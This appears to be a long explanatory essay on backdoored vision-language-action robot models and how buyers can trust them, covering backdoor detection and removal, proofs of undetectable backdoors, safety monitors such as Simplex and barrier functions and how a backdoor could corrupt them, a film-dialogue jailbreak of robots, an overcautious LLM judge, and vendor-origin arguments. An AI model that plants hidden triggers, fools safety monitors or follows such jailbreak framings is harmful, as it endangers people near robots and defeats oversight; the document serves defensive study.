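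The researchers inserted 91 harmful behaviours into ordinary household plans and tried six language models as judges. When a judge read the whole plan at once, at least 90% of the plans it flagged were harmful, and it caught between 51% and 96% of the harmful plans, depending on the model. Checking step by step helped the three weaker judges catch more, but made the three stronger ones overcautious. With Grok-3-mini, the share of flagged plans that were harmful fell from 93% to 69%, partly because it flagged steps that were merely wasteful, such as throwing away clean towels. All six models are now old, and current ones may well do better. The paper includes a real robot carrying out a harmful plan that ends with medicine in a rubbish bin, but it gives no detection rates for physical robots.

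PROTEA can judge only what appears in the plan. If the plan correctly has the arm carry a knife to the sink, but a backdoor in the VLA opens the gripper on the way, the judge cannot detect the problem. The buyer also needs a reason to trust the judge.

### Removing a backdoor after finding it

Locating a backdoor does not automatically show how to remove it. Khilar restored the original values of all the weights in which the trigger had been visible, but the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from the activations of language models whose triggers made them switch from English to French or German. Some internal features detected the trigger almost perfectly but did not control the switch. Suppressing other features stopped the switch.

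Retraining works better if the defender has examples of the trigger. In *TMT*, the researchers recorded the backdoored VLA's movements without the trigger, which were normal, then trained a copy to make the same movements whether or not the trigger was in view. With the trigger present, success on the instructed tasks rose from almost zero to between 92.2% and 95.5% for the three attacks. Success without the trigger changed by at most 2.2 percentage points. The researchers call this evaluation preliminary.

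An engineer who discovered that a yellow glove triggers the bin-to-tray arm's backdoor could probably train the response away, but she would not know whether the model had a second trigger. Reese and colleagues consider removing a backdoor completely without harming normal performance an unsolved problem, because a defender can reduce the threat but cannot be certain that nothing remains.

### Backdoors that no practical test can detect

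These methods might all improve, but they have a mathematical limit. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, for some models, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. What counts as undetectable depends on what the tester can see.

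A tester with query access can submit inputs and observe outputs. With this access, the backdoor is undetectable if no efficient tester can find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. The trainer can achieve this for any classifier by using digital signatures, which are codes that a program can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. For example, if a bank outsources a model for approving loans, the trainer could hide a valid signature in tiny changes to an application, such as the last digits of the requested amount, and the model would approve it. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to find such an application.

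This proof needs only the weak assumption that one-way functions exist, as *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes. These functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and almost all cryptography depends on their existence. On a robot, the signature would have to reach the model intact, which is easy in a typed instruction but much harder in a camera image of a real room.

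With full access, the tester has all the weights and the training data. Let h be an honestly trained model, h̃ a backdoored one, and D any efficient test that outputs 1 for "backdoored". The backdoor is undetectable if

|P[D(h̃) = 1] − P[D(h) = 1]|

is negligible, so that the test accuses both models equally often. This is a much stronger guarantee, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved it for only two kinds of model. One uses random Fourier features, a technique from 2007 that passes the data through randomly chosen waves and fits a simple model to the result. The other is a ReLU network with a single hidden layer of random weights. In both cases, the trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

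The proof for Fourier features assumes that a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors is hard, which is true if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. The proof for ReLU networks instead assumes that it is hard to find a faint hidden pattern in random data, so it would hold even if the lattice assumption failed.

Neither kind of model resembles a VLA, which has billions of trained weights in many layers. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) later extended the result to any training procedure, provided the developer then obfuscates the model, which means rewriting it so that nobody can work out how it functions. Ordinary robot developers do not do this. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* constructs backdoors that no test could detect, even with unlimited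 computing power. Nobody has proved that a backdoor in an ordinary VLA is undetectable, but given these results, a buyer cannot count on a future scanner that works for every model.

The limit is also less severe when attackers can only supply poisoned data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker whose secret rule for recognising triggers enters the training only through the labels on examples. If training on those examples plants the backdoor, the model has learned the rule from them. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training to get a working trigger detector. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot plant the backdoor this way either. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, every effective backdoor could be reconstructed.

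Kaneko's argument assumes that the defender has examples of the trigger, which a buyer may get only after an accident. The argument also doesn't apply to a base-model developer, who controls both the random numbers and the weights.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

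Their simplest example is a program P that adds numbers modulo n, meaning that it starts again from 0 on reaching n. It gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs, and an attacker may know which ones. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u and has the program calculate

(x + u) + (y − u).

With n = 100, x = 7, y = 5 and u = 30, the program adds 7 and 30 to get 37, subtracts 30 from 5 to get 75, and adds 37 and 75 to get 12. The user never submits the original question, so a wrong answer planted for 7 + 5 has no effect. One of the three answers may still be wrong, but the user can repeat the procedure with new random numbers and take the most common result.

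The researchers proved that similar methods work for machine-learning models, using only queries to the model. The defence therefore works even against backdoors that no efficient test can detect. However, it requires the correct answers to follow a suitable pattern at least approximately. The proofs cover linear functions, polynomials and a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees.

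The technique works for addition because the user can disguise the question and then recover the right answer from the response. Nobody knows how to do this for a robot's camera image. If an engineer added random numbers to a picture of the bin, the VLA would receive a meaningless picture, and the engineer would have no formula for recovering the right movement from its response. The researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day protect real-world models.

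## Limiting what an untrusted controller can do

A buyer who cannot rule out a backdoor can still limit the damage from one. The light barrier in front of the bin-to-tray arm stops the arm when somebody breaks a beam, whether the network has made an ordinary mistake, is responding to a yellow glove or is working perfectly. Unlike a backdoor detector such as TMT, the barrier works without any information from inside the network. If a safety layer keeps the robot within safe limits and is simple enough for engineers to check, the buyer may not need to trust the learned controller.

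*AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) argues for "safety layers that don't depend on the AI being right", such as zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter and a physical emergency brake. Engineers have long used this approach in aircraft and medical devices.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

The best-known general design is Simplex, which Lui Sha described in 2001 in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. It combines two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other (Crenshaw, 2008).

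Sha explains the idea with a sorting program in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008). Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program sorts lists correctly but cannot prove the same for a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list, but not add, change or delete entries. A small proven program then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final list is always correct even if the fast program is full of errors.

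Before a robot executes a command from a complex controller, a monitor can check whether the movement would leave the robot in a state from which a simple controller could keep it safe. If it would, the robot executes the command, even though the monitor usually cannot check whether the movement is correct. Otherwise, the monitor rejects the command and the simple controller takes over. For the bin-to-tray arm, the complex controller would be the VLA, and the simple one might only brake.

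Sha's main practical example is the Boeing 777. A sophisticated controller normally flies the plane, and a second controller uses control laws from the older 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the plane within conditions that the older control laws can handle.

The design works only if faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the monitor or the simple controller. The simple controller must also act in time and work correctly despite every fault the designers have assumed possible.

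### When the monitor has to act

Suppose the arm moves at v = 1 m/s and can brake at a = 5 m/s². It needs 0.2 seconds to stop, and in that time it travels

v²/(2a) = 1²/(2 × 5) = 0.1 m.

The arm also keeps moving while the monitor reads its sensors, computes a result and engages the brakes. If that takes 0.1 seconds, the arm travels 0.1 metres before it starts to brake and another 0.1 metres before it stops, so the monitor has to act when the arm is still 0.2 metres from an obstacle. If the monitor acted at 0.15 metres, the arm would hit the obstacle at about 0.7 m/s.

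Someone walking toward the arm at 1.6 m/s covers 0.48 metres in the 0.3 seconds the arm takes to stop, which raises the necessary distance to 0.68 metres. If the arm moved at only 0.25 m/s, it would stop sooner and 0.27 metres would be enough, mostly to allow for the person's movement.

The calculation does not depend on the network's weights, so it holds for both a clean model and a backdoored one. It is valid only if the arm never exceeds 1 m/s, even during the delay, so the speed limit must also be outside the network's control. The braking figure must be correct for the heaviest part the arm might carry.

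### Control barrier functions

Emergency braking interrupts the work, so engineers often prefer to correct a movement slightly before it becomes dangerous. A control barrier function h measures how far the robot is from danger, for instance the distance between gripper and obstacle minus a safety margin. The robot is safe as long as h is not negative. In the version that English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, describe, every command must satisfy

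h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(now), with γ between 0 and 1.

With γ = 0.2, the gripper may cover at most a fifth of its remaining distance to the boundary in each cycle. If h is 10 centimetres, it must be at least 8 centimetres after the next cycle and 6.4 centimetres after the following one. The gripper can keep approaching the boundary, ever more slowly, but can't cross it. If the VLA's command breaks this rule, a program replaces it with the closest command that follows the rule.

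The guarantee requires a permissible command in every cycle. There may be none if a heavy load keeps the arm from slowing down enough. A filter that considers only the next movement can also get the arm stuck in a position where every way forward is forbidden.

### Limits on speed, distance and force

The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete installation. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* reports that the European Union listed both parts as harmonised standards on 7 September 2026. A manufacturer that follows them can therefore presume that it meets the safety requirements they cover in EU machinery law.

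The standard requires an emergency stop, a protective stop that devices such as light barriers can trigger, and a reduced-speed function that holds the robot to 250 millimetres per second or less. It also describes three ways for people and robots to share a space. A person can guide the robot by hand. The robot can monitor its distance from people and adjust its speed, which puts the stopping calculation into practice. The installer can also limit the robot's power and force so that contact does not injure anyone. This last method has force limits for broad contact and pressure limits for sharp edges, and the standard distinguishes a trapped hand from an arm that the robot pushes aside.

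By default, the protective stop and the speed limit must reach performance level d, which means an average of less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Engineers can calculate this rate for a light barrier from the known failure rates of its components and the duplication of its circuits, but showing it for a learned controller would take 3 million hours of operation without a dangerous failure. This difference is the strongest argument for bounding a learned controller instead of trying to verify the network.

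In the introduction to Part 1, ISO (2025) avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only a complete application can be validated as collaborative. An arm moving at a given speed might be harmless when holding a foam block but dangerous when holding a knife. An installer can assess a fixed application once, but a general-purpose robot may change its application by picking up a different object.

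### Robots that fall without power

The classic safe state for a robot arm bolted to the floor is to have no power. The motors stop, brakes hold the joints, and a broken wire has the same effect as the emergency stop. A humanoid needs its motors to stay upright, so cutting the power to protect someone nearby can make the heavy machine fall on them.

Agility Robotics ran into this problem with its humanoid robot Digit. An early version depended on a safety controller outside the robot and fell when communication failed, according to the company's *Built for the Real World*. Agility then put a dedicated safety computer inside the robot and added a category 1 stop, which Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* describes as keeping the motors powered until the robot has slowed down. This lets Digit stop gently without falling over, according to heise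 online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Agility still considered these measures insufficient and kept its robots behind barriers.

To perform a controlled stop, the simple controller has to keep the robot balanced, which makes the controller more complex. If the stop relied on a balancing network like the one in Figure's Helix 02, the fallback would also depend on a learned controller. A separate hand-written program that makes the robot crouch would avoid this, but engineers would have to show that it works from any posture the network might leave the robot in.

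Digit 5, which Agility presented in September 2026, is meant to work without barriers. When it detects a person, it moves out of the way, stops or sits down (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*). The detection relies on AI, so part of the safety layer is now difficult to check. Agility addresses this by measuring how often the detection fails and continuing to monitor it after delivery.

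Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that the company has more than 65,000 hours of operating experience. Even if there were no dangerous failures in that time, this would only show that the rate of such failures is below about one per 22,000 hours. The earlier models also had to work behind barriers, so their record is weak evidence about a robot that works without barriers.

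Standards for such machines are unfinished. The British standards body BSI points out that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of robots moving around, while the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that must balance. A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to cover them. In mid-2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft that members were still reviewing. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to Novanta's *how global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, so publication before 2028 seems unlikely. The draft covers only workplaces that the public cannot freely enter, and a second part on installation will come later.

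China has published six national standards for humanoids, which take effect on 1 April 2027. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) reports a recommended maximum speed of 0.5 m/s near people, twice the reduced-speed limit in ISO 10218.

### Safety layers on vision-language-action models

In 2025 and 2026, researchers began adding barrier functions and similar filters to VLAs. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a safety layer called AEGIS and a version of the LIBERO tasks with obstacles. In AEGIS, a language model that accepts images identifies the object most likely to be in the way, and an object detector and depth cameras locate it. AEGIS then fits one egg-shaped volume around the obstacle and another around the gripper, and a barrier function keeps the two volumes apart.

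Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, added obstacles that move during the task. Both teams used π0.5. A third experiment, in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026), used a real robot that had to reach places named in an instruction.

| Study and setting | Runs with a collision, without and with the layer | Task success, without and with the layer |
|---|---|---|
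| Hu and colleagues, all tasks | 82.9% → 31.1% | 57.8% → 67.5% |
| Hu and colleagues, long tasks | 83.5% → 40.2% | 54.3% → 46.3% |
| Park and colleagues, moving obstacle, "Spatial" tasks | 84.5% → 29.0% | 86.5% → 66.5% |
| Park and colleagues, moving obstacle, "Object" tasks | 48.5% → 14.0% | 48.5% → 78.5% |
| *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, real robot | 27.8% → 0% | 61.1% → 61.1% |

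The layers prevented most collisions in four of the five settings and about half in the fifth. They also often improved task success, because an arm that knocks over a carton may then be unable to reach what is behind it. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) studied simulated robots that navigate through buildings and found that between 38.5% and 56.8% of their successful runs included a collision. When collisions blocked the robot's way, a simple guard that vetoed risky steps likewise raised the success rate, by 6.9 to 29.3 percentage points.

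Hu and colleagues observed that their layer's corrections sometimes lifted the arm higher than it had been in most of the training data. The VLA then behaved erratically and did not recover, which may be why success fell on long tasks.

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper cannot hit the obstacle if the system has located the obstacle accurately and enclosed it completely. In practice, almost a third of the runs included a collision. The layer sometimes picked the wrong object or underestimated its size. It also guarded only the gripper, so the rest of the arm could hit things, and an attacker who knew this could train the arm to strike with its elbow.

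English and colleagues correct a chunk of ten movements while the VLA is still computing it, so the arm can start avoiding an obstacle early. They report that 82.8% of runs had no collisions and 81.6% completed the task, compared with 77.9% and 68.1% for a filter that corrects one movement at a time. But they took the obstacles' positions directly from the simulator, which removed the main source of error in AEGIS.

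A filter can be useless if it relies on outdated obstacle positions. On one group of tasks with moving obstacles, Park and colleagues tested a filter that located the obstacle only at the start. The collision rate was 90.5%, compared with 90.0% without a filter. Their own filter, which updated the positions in every cycle, reduced the rate to 30.5%.

### Sensors shared with the untrusted part

The filter of Park and colleagues must not treat the object the arm is meant to grasp as an obstacle. It identifies that object using the VLA's own attention, which shows what part of the image matters most for the movement. This is fast and needs no extra training. But if a backdoor shifted the attention to a person's hand, the filter could mistake the hand for the target and stop protecting the person from the arm. This reliance on the VLA violates Sha's condition that the complex part must not be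 able to corrupt the simple one.

Sharing a camera is a milder form of the same problem. If somebody knocks the camera out of position, the VLA and the filter may both misjudge where the hand is. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, the robot's safety layer had its own laser scanner. When the tracking system reported a wrong position, the robot failed its task but still avoided the obstacles. The test had only 18 runs, so the true collision rate could still be 15%, but the design follows Sha's principle.

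Separate sensors are not enough if the vendor can change the safety layer remotely. An update that raises the speed limit from 0.25 to 1 m/s invalidates the installer's calculation, so a buyer should know who can change these limits and whether that requires physical access.

### Harms within the limits

In Sha's sorting example, the checker can recognise a correct result because "in order" is easy to define. A robot's safety layer checks distances, speeds and forces, but a robot can pass all these checks and still do the wrong thing. It can bring a patient the wrong medicine while moving slowly, keeping its distance and setting the cup down gently. A robot that hands someone a knife blade-first may stay far below 250 millimetres per second. Barez's example is a kettle, where the same tilt can pour boiling water into a mug or onto a child's hand.

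Barez and colleagues also got robots to do dangerous things using only text prompts. The robots refused openly malicious commands but complied when the researchers presented the request as dialogue for a film. In one trial, a commercial robot dog looked for crowds as places to put an explosive device, which broke no physical limit because the robot only had to walk around and look at people.

A second model can check whether a plan makes sense, as in PROTEA, but that model is also a large network that nobody can fully inspect. Safety standards also leave out much of this area. According to ISO (2025), Part 2 of ISO 10218 does not apply to healthcare, household use or places open to the public, or cover hazards from dangerous loads such as acids.

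Safety layers also cannot prevent a robot from stopping, because they are designed to allow it. A backdoor that froze every arm in a factory on a certain day would violate none of these limits, and the owner would be left with machines disabled by their own software, as the operators of the Newag trains were.

Limits on movement also do not restrict what a robot records or sends. A humanoid can stand still while its cameras film a production line and its software uploads the footage. Preventing this requires network security, which robot safety research has treated less thoroughly. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety.

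### Shrinking the gaps

A buyer can reply that most of these harms require a robot that does varied tasks, works near people and has a network connection. If the bin-to-tray arm stands behind a fence, handles only metal parts and has no network connection, it cannot give anyone the wrong medicine or upload a video. A backdoor could still make it drop parts or stop working, but the buyer can count dropped parts and keep a spare arm. For a job like this, outside limits remove nearly all need to trust the model's developer.

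These restrictions make the robot harder to deploy and less useful, though. Without a connection, the robot cannot use a model that runs on the vendor's server, and somebody has to install each update by hand. Fences take up space and keep the robot away from work that people do. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, argues in the Bloomberg report republished by Claims Journal that nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needs its own 10-by-20 set of plexiglass walls. Restricting the arm to one kind of part also gives up much of the flexibility that led the buyer to choose a VLA over a written program. A hospital can limit how hard a robot pushes, but it cannot fence the robot off from patients if it wants the robot to fetch medicine, talk to patients and learn new tasks.

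## The argument for trusting by vendor and origin

A hospital that must let a robot work among patients will probably ask who made it. To judge how much the answer should matter, it helps to distinguish relying on a machine from trusting the people who made it.

### Relying on a robot and trusting its maker

In the influential philosophical essay *Trust and Antitrust*, Baier (1986) describes trust as reliance on another person's good will. Relying on someone's habits or fears is not enough. Kant's neighbours used his regular walks as a clock. If he had overslept, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* makes the same point about alarm clocks, which can fail their owners but cannot betray them. In this sense, nobody can trust the bin-to-tray arm. The buyer is disappointed if it drops a part, but the vendor has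 betrayed her if it knew that the arm would do so and kept quiet.

Trusting someone also means relying on them to be both able and willing to do the job. A robot maker may be too incompetent to notice a backdoor in a base model it bought, or it may have bad intentions and plant its own. Trust is also usually limited to particular tasks, so the hospital might trust a vendor to keep the robot running but not to handle camera footage from the wards.

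Good will is a lot to expect from a company. Baier considers customers who keep buying from a local shop after somebody has poisoned food on its shelves. Whether or not the shopkeeper cares about his customers, they can rely on his concern for profits to make him take precautions. The political scientist Russell Hardin bases trust itself on this kind of motive. In a passage from his 2002 book that InterPARES Trust quotes, he says that I trust you because you value our continuing relationship and so have your own reasons to take my interests into account. On this view, a buyer can trust a vendor that hopes to sell her another robot.

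The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Hardin's account seems to describe only reliability. Its example is an employer who treats the women on his staff well because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. He can ignore their interest in not being objectified as long as they don't find out. Robot buyers face a similar problem, because a vendor's wish for repeat business protects only those interests whose neglect the buyer would notice. She will notice dropped parts within a day but may never notice a hidden trigger, so the vendor's commercial self-interest is a poor safeguard against the defects that are hardest to find.

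### The argument step by step

The case for judging a robot by its maker has five premises and a conclusion:

1. The buyer cannot fully inspect the model.
2. Tests cannot exclude a planted trigger.
3. Outside limits leave some harms possible.
4. The maker could plant a backdoor or overlook one that somebody else planted.
5. Makers differ observably in motive, competence and accountability.
6. Therefore, the maker's identity is evidence about the risk that remains.

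The experiments and proofs already described provide good evidence that inspection, tests and safety layers have limits. Together, these limits mean that some uncertainty will remain after the buyer has done everything she reasonably can. The fourth premise is hard to deny because the maker has access to the weights and depends on other firms' models and data.

Most disputes concern the claim that makers differ in ways buyers can observe. If every maker were equally likely to plant or overlook a backdoor, a buyer could learn nothing about that risk from the maker's name, however poor her tests were. The conclusion is only that a maker's identity is evidence, which may be weak. The further conclusion that a buyer should prefer makers from her own country also requires country to be a good guide to motive, competence or accountability.

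### What a clean test result leaves

Let p be the chance, before any testing, that a model has a backdoor, and let d be the share of backdoored models that the buyer's tests would catch. Assume for simplicity that the tests never raise a false alarm. A model can pass because it has a backdoor that the tests miss, with probability p(1 − d), or because it has none, with probability 1 − p. These add up to 1 − pd. Bayes' rule, which shows how to update a probability in the light of new evidence, then gives

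P(backdoor | clean result) = p(1 − d)/(1 − pd).

Suppose that 200 of 10,000 models have a backdoor, so p is 2%. Tests that catch 5% of the backdoors find 10 of them. The other 190 are among the 9,990 models that pass, so a model that passes still has a 1.9% chance of having a backdoor. Tests that catch 99% find 198 and leave 2 among the 9,802 that pass, which lowers the chance to 0.02%.

The table compares this with a second maker, for which p is only 0.1%.

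| Share of backdoors the tests catch | Chance left if p = 2% | Chance left if p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9% | 0.095% |
| 50% | 1.0% | 0.05% |
| 99% | 0.02% | 0.001% |

In every row, the first maker's model is about 20 times as likely to have a backdoor as the second's. With strong tests, both chances are so small that the buyer might reasonably choose the cheaper robot. With weak tests, the difference between the two chances is almost as large as it was before testing, so her choice depends on her view of the maker.

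Ordinary trials are unlikely to reveal a backdoor with a rare trigger. For example, 300 trials had only about a 3% chance of including the yellow glove. Access to the weights makes a backdoor easier to detect, but a skilled attacker can make it harder. Tests may therefore miss backdoors planted by the makers most capable of planting them.

Bayes' rule explains why origin can matter, but how much it matters depends on p, which nobody has measured for any company or country. The 2% is only an illustration. To measure p, researchers would have to examine many models with a method that reliably detects backdoors, and buyers who could use that method directly would hardly need to know p. Someone who starts at 10% will still be at about 9.5% after a clean result from the weak tests, and someone who starts at 0.001% will also barely move.

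### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's reply

*Reflections on Trusting Trust*, a lecture by Ken Thompson (1984), a co-creator of the Unix operating system, is the classic statement of the problem. It describes an attack through a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine code. Thompson first added a rule to a compiler that made it change Unix's login program during translation so that the program accepted a password he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source code could have noticed this rule, so he added a second one, which made the compiler insert both rules whenever it translated its own source code. After translating the altered source once, he could delete both rules from it. The source code of the compiler and the login program was now clean, but every new version of the compiler would still contain the attack.

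Thompson concluded that people can fully trust only programs they have written entirely themselves. He joked that they should especially distrust "code from companies that employ people like me." The joke implies an argument for judging software by its vendor, because someone who checks every line of the source still depends on whoever supplied the compiler.

A good reply to Thompson took two decades. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler's 2009 dissertation, sets out a way to detect the attack. In the simplest case, an engineer has a suspect compiler A and its source code. She compiles that source with an unrelated compiler T. The result, B, has different machine code from A but should do the same job if the source describes A correctly. She then uses B to compile the same source again. If A has not been tampered with, the output should match it bit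 for bit. If A contains Thompson's rules, the output will differ from A unless T contains a matching trick.

The method requires a compiler that always produces the same output from the same input. T does not have to be trustworthy in general, as long as it contains nothing that affects this check. The engineer can choose T after the attacker has acted. Wheeler demonstrated the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and one that was deliberately corrupted. He stresses that a match means only that the engineer can find out what the compiler does by reading its source, not that the compiler is harmless.

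Model training has only a partial equivalent. A vendor could publish its training program, data and random numbers, and somebody else could repeat the training and compare the weights. An exact match is hard to get because large training runs divide their additions among many processors, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions. Repeating the training of a base model would also cost far more than most buyers could pay. The engineer could not switch to different training software, as Wheeler switches compilers, because the weights would differ even if everyone were honest. Wheeler's second translation cancels such differences, but training has no corresponding step.

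An exact match would also prove less than it does for a compiler. It would show that the weights came from the published program and data, but the engineer still could not tell from them what the arm will do. The second run would reproduce a backdoor if the data contained poisoned demonstrations, or if the vendor had hidden one in its choice of random numbers, as in the proofs of Goldwasser and colleagues.

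The demonstrations are the nearest thing to readable source code. The last round of training may use fewer than 200 of them, so the engineer could watch every recording and do that training herself, but she would still depend on the base model's developer for the base model.

### What makers have to lose

Accountability is the easiest difference between makers for a buyer to check. To make a vendor pay for harm its robot causes, the buyer needs a contract that does not exclude the claim, a court that can reach the vendor's assets, and proof of what went wrong. The hospital can look into the contract and the assets before it buys. Liability can also cover honest mistakes, which gives the vendor a reason to look for unexpected behaviour as well as sabotage. The vendor's location therefore matters even if nobody suspects bad intentions, because a company with a local subsidiary and insurance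 is easier to sue than one with neither.

Proof is the weak point, because the weights do not show who planted a trigger, or whether anybody did. Suppose a vendor cares only about money, would gain G from planting a backdoor, and would lose L if someone exposed it, which has probability e. The threat deters the vendor only if

e × L > G.

If exposed misconduct would cost the vendor $500 million, a 10% chance of exposure would deter it from any misconduct that gains it less than $50 million. A 0.1% chance would deter it only when the gain is below $500,000.

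Damage to reputation can also be smaller than one might expect. According to mBank, no customer had cancelled a contract because of Dragon Sector's findings about the Newag trains, even years after the group presented them. Lawsuits and lost sales will not restrain a company whose government can force it to cooperate and punish it more severely for refusing.

A first-time buyer may still have little else to go on. Hardin's *The Street-Level Epistemology of Trust* (1992) treats trust as a practical question of what a particular person knows, and long, close relationships are only one source of that knowledge. A hospital buying its first robot has no such relationship with the vendor, so it may have to rely on the company's public record, its finances and other customers' experience. A government with an intelligence service can know much more, so the two could reasonably reach different judgements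 about the same vendor.

### Testimony from a competitor

In March 2026, Boston Dynamics, the US company that makes the robot dog Spot, made a version of this argument to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. Malchano (2026), its vice president of software, testified that "it can be practically impossible to rule out tampering by adverse interests" if the manufacturer is responsible for it. Fiorillo (2026), the company's chief legal officer, repeated this to another subcommittee in June and added that advanced mobile robots must remain available from "trusted domestic sources".

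Boston Dynamics competes with the firms that such testimony puts under suspicion. The company says its Spot robot dominated the market for research robots from 2020 to 2022, before cheaper Chinese models, particularly Unitree's, took over. Both witnesses asked Congress to support the US robot industry.

The statement about tampering is still plausible, because it follows from the limits of inspection and testing, but it applies equally to Boston Dynamics' own robots. Malchano needs his further claim, that robots from adversarial nations carry "larger probabilities" of backdoors and remote access, to favour one maker over another. That is a claim about p, for which he gives no figure. He says he knows of no comprehensive government-led study and asks Congress to commission one.

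### The evidence on Unitree

Unitree, a Chinese maker of robot dogs and humanoids, is a good test of whether makers differ in observable ways, because security researchers have examined several of its products.

The first case is the Go1 robot dog. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* reports that Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found a preinstalled service that customers had not been told about. Without logging in, anyone could use a public web interface to see where the robots were and watch live camera images from those that were online. If the owner had kept the default password, an intruder could also take full control. Robots at MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon may have been exposed at some point. The service, which Axios calls a backdoor, was a remote-access channel in ordinary software.

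Unitree replied that hackers had illegally obtained the management key of an outside company's cloud service. It said it had shut the service down, that newer models were unaffected, and that such services were common in robots. Makris could not say whether Unitree had meant to create a surveillance channel or had programmed carelessly. A spy would presumably want exclusive access, so an interface open to everyone would be an odd choice, although it would also be easier to pass off as a mistake.

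In September 2025, the same researchers published a flaw in the Bluetooth connection that several Unitree robots use to receive Wi-Fi settings. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) explains that the robots shared the same built-in encryption keys and that an attacker could make them run text in the settings as commands. Anyone within Bluetooth range could take complete control of a robot, which could then infect others nearby. The researchers had contacted Unitree in May, but the company stopped responding in July. On 29 September, nine days after the researchers went public, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would distribute them soon.

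The third finding is that the G1 humanoid sent reports to outside servers without notifying the user. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, recorded ten minutes of its network traffic and found that it sent a report every 300 seconds. The reports covered its battery, orientation, joint torque and temperature, and which services were running. The researchers call the robot a "covert surveillance node", which goes further than their evidence. They found software that could capture sound, video and maps of the surroundings, but they acknowledge that they could not confirm that the robot sent any of these out.

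They also describe the G1's security as the most mature they have seen in a commercial robot. This praise needs some caution, because they say in their comparison that the G1 has no hard-coded secrets but report hard-coded encryption keys in the same paper.

These findings help a buyer judge Unitree's competence and openness. Shared keys are a basic security mistake, and a company that ignores warnings for months is likely to be slow to act on the next one too. The findings are much weaker evidence of motive. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that he did not know whether Unitree introduced such flaws on purpose or through sloppy development, and that he considered both equally bad. They may be equally bad for a buyer who only wants to keep intruders out, but a buyer estimating the chance of a planted backdoor needs to know which it was.

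It is also hard to say whether Unitree is worse than its competitors. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded a robot security company, says researchers concentrate on Unitree because its robots are affordable and easy to get. He says other manufacturers also ignore security reports. A robot maker with no published flaws may have better software, or its robots may be too expensive for researchers to take apart.

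None of the three findings is direct evidence about model weights. NIST, the US standards agency, records the Bluetooth flaw as a fault in firmware that several Unitree robot models share. An intruder with complete control of a robot might be able to replace its weights. That would make Unitree's robots easier for outsiders to tamper with, but it would not imply that Unitree had tampered with them.

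### Country as a stand-in for the vendor

Critics can object that country of origin is a crude substitute for knowledge of the vendor. Malchano counts dozens of Chinese humanoid companies besides Unitree, and they may differ widely in ownership, engineering and dependence on the state. Once a buyer knows these things about a company, its country of origin is useful only for what those facts don't cover.

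A vendor's origin may still be informative, since its home government can compel it to cooperate. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues warn that China's cybersecurity law could give the state access to data sent to servers there. US authorities have comparable powers, including subpoenas, the CLOUD Act, which covers data that US providers hold anywhere in the world, and National Security Letters, which need no judge's approval. A hospital in Germany could worry about either country. How much it should worry depends on its own government's relations with each, so p may differ between buyers of the same robot. But a government's power to demand data is only weak evidence that it would order a company to plant a backdoor.

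A country label can also be misleading. According to Malchano, other companies seem to sell Unitree's robots widely in the United States under their own brands. Fenkell (2026), who represented the data company Scale AI at the same hearing, put China's share of the commercially available robot-data industry at roughly 90%. That is an internal estimate from a company that sells training data, but if the true share is even half that, many robots assembled elsewhere will have learned from Chinese recordings.

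The best defence of judging robots by country of origin is that it is quick. Officials enforcing something like the US import ban need a quick test because they cannot investigate every vendor's engineering. A buyer choosing between three robots has more time to examine each one, and so has less excuse for relying on country alone.
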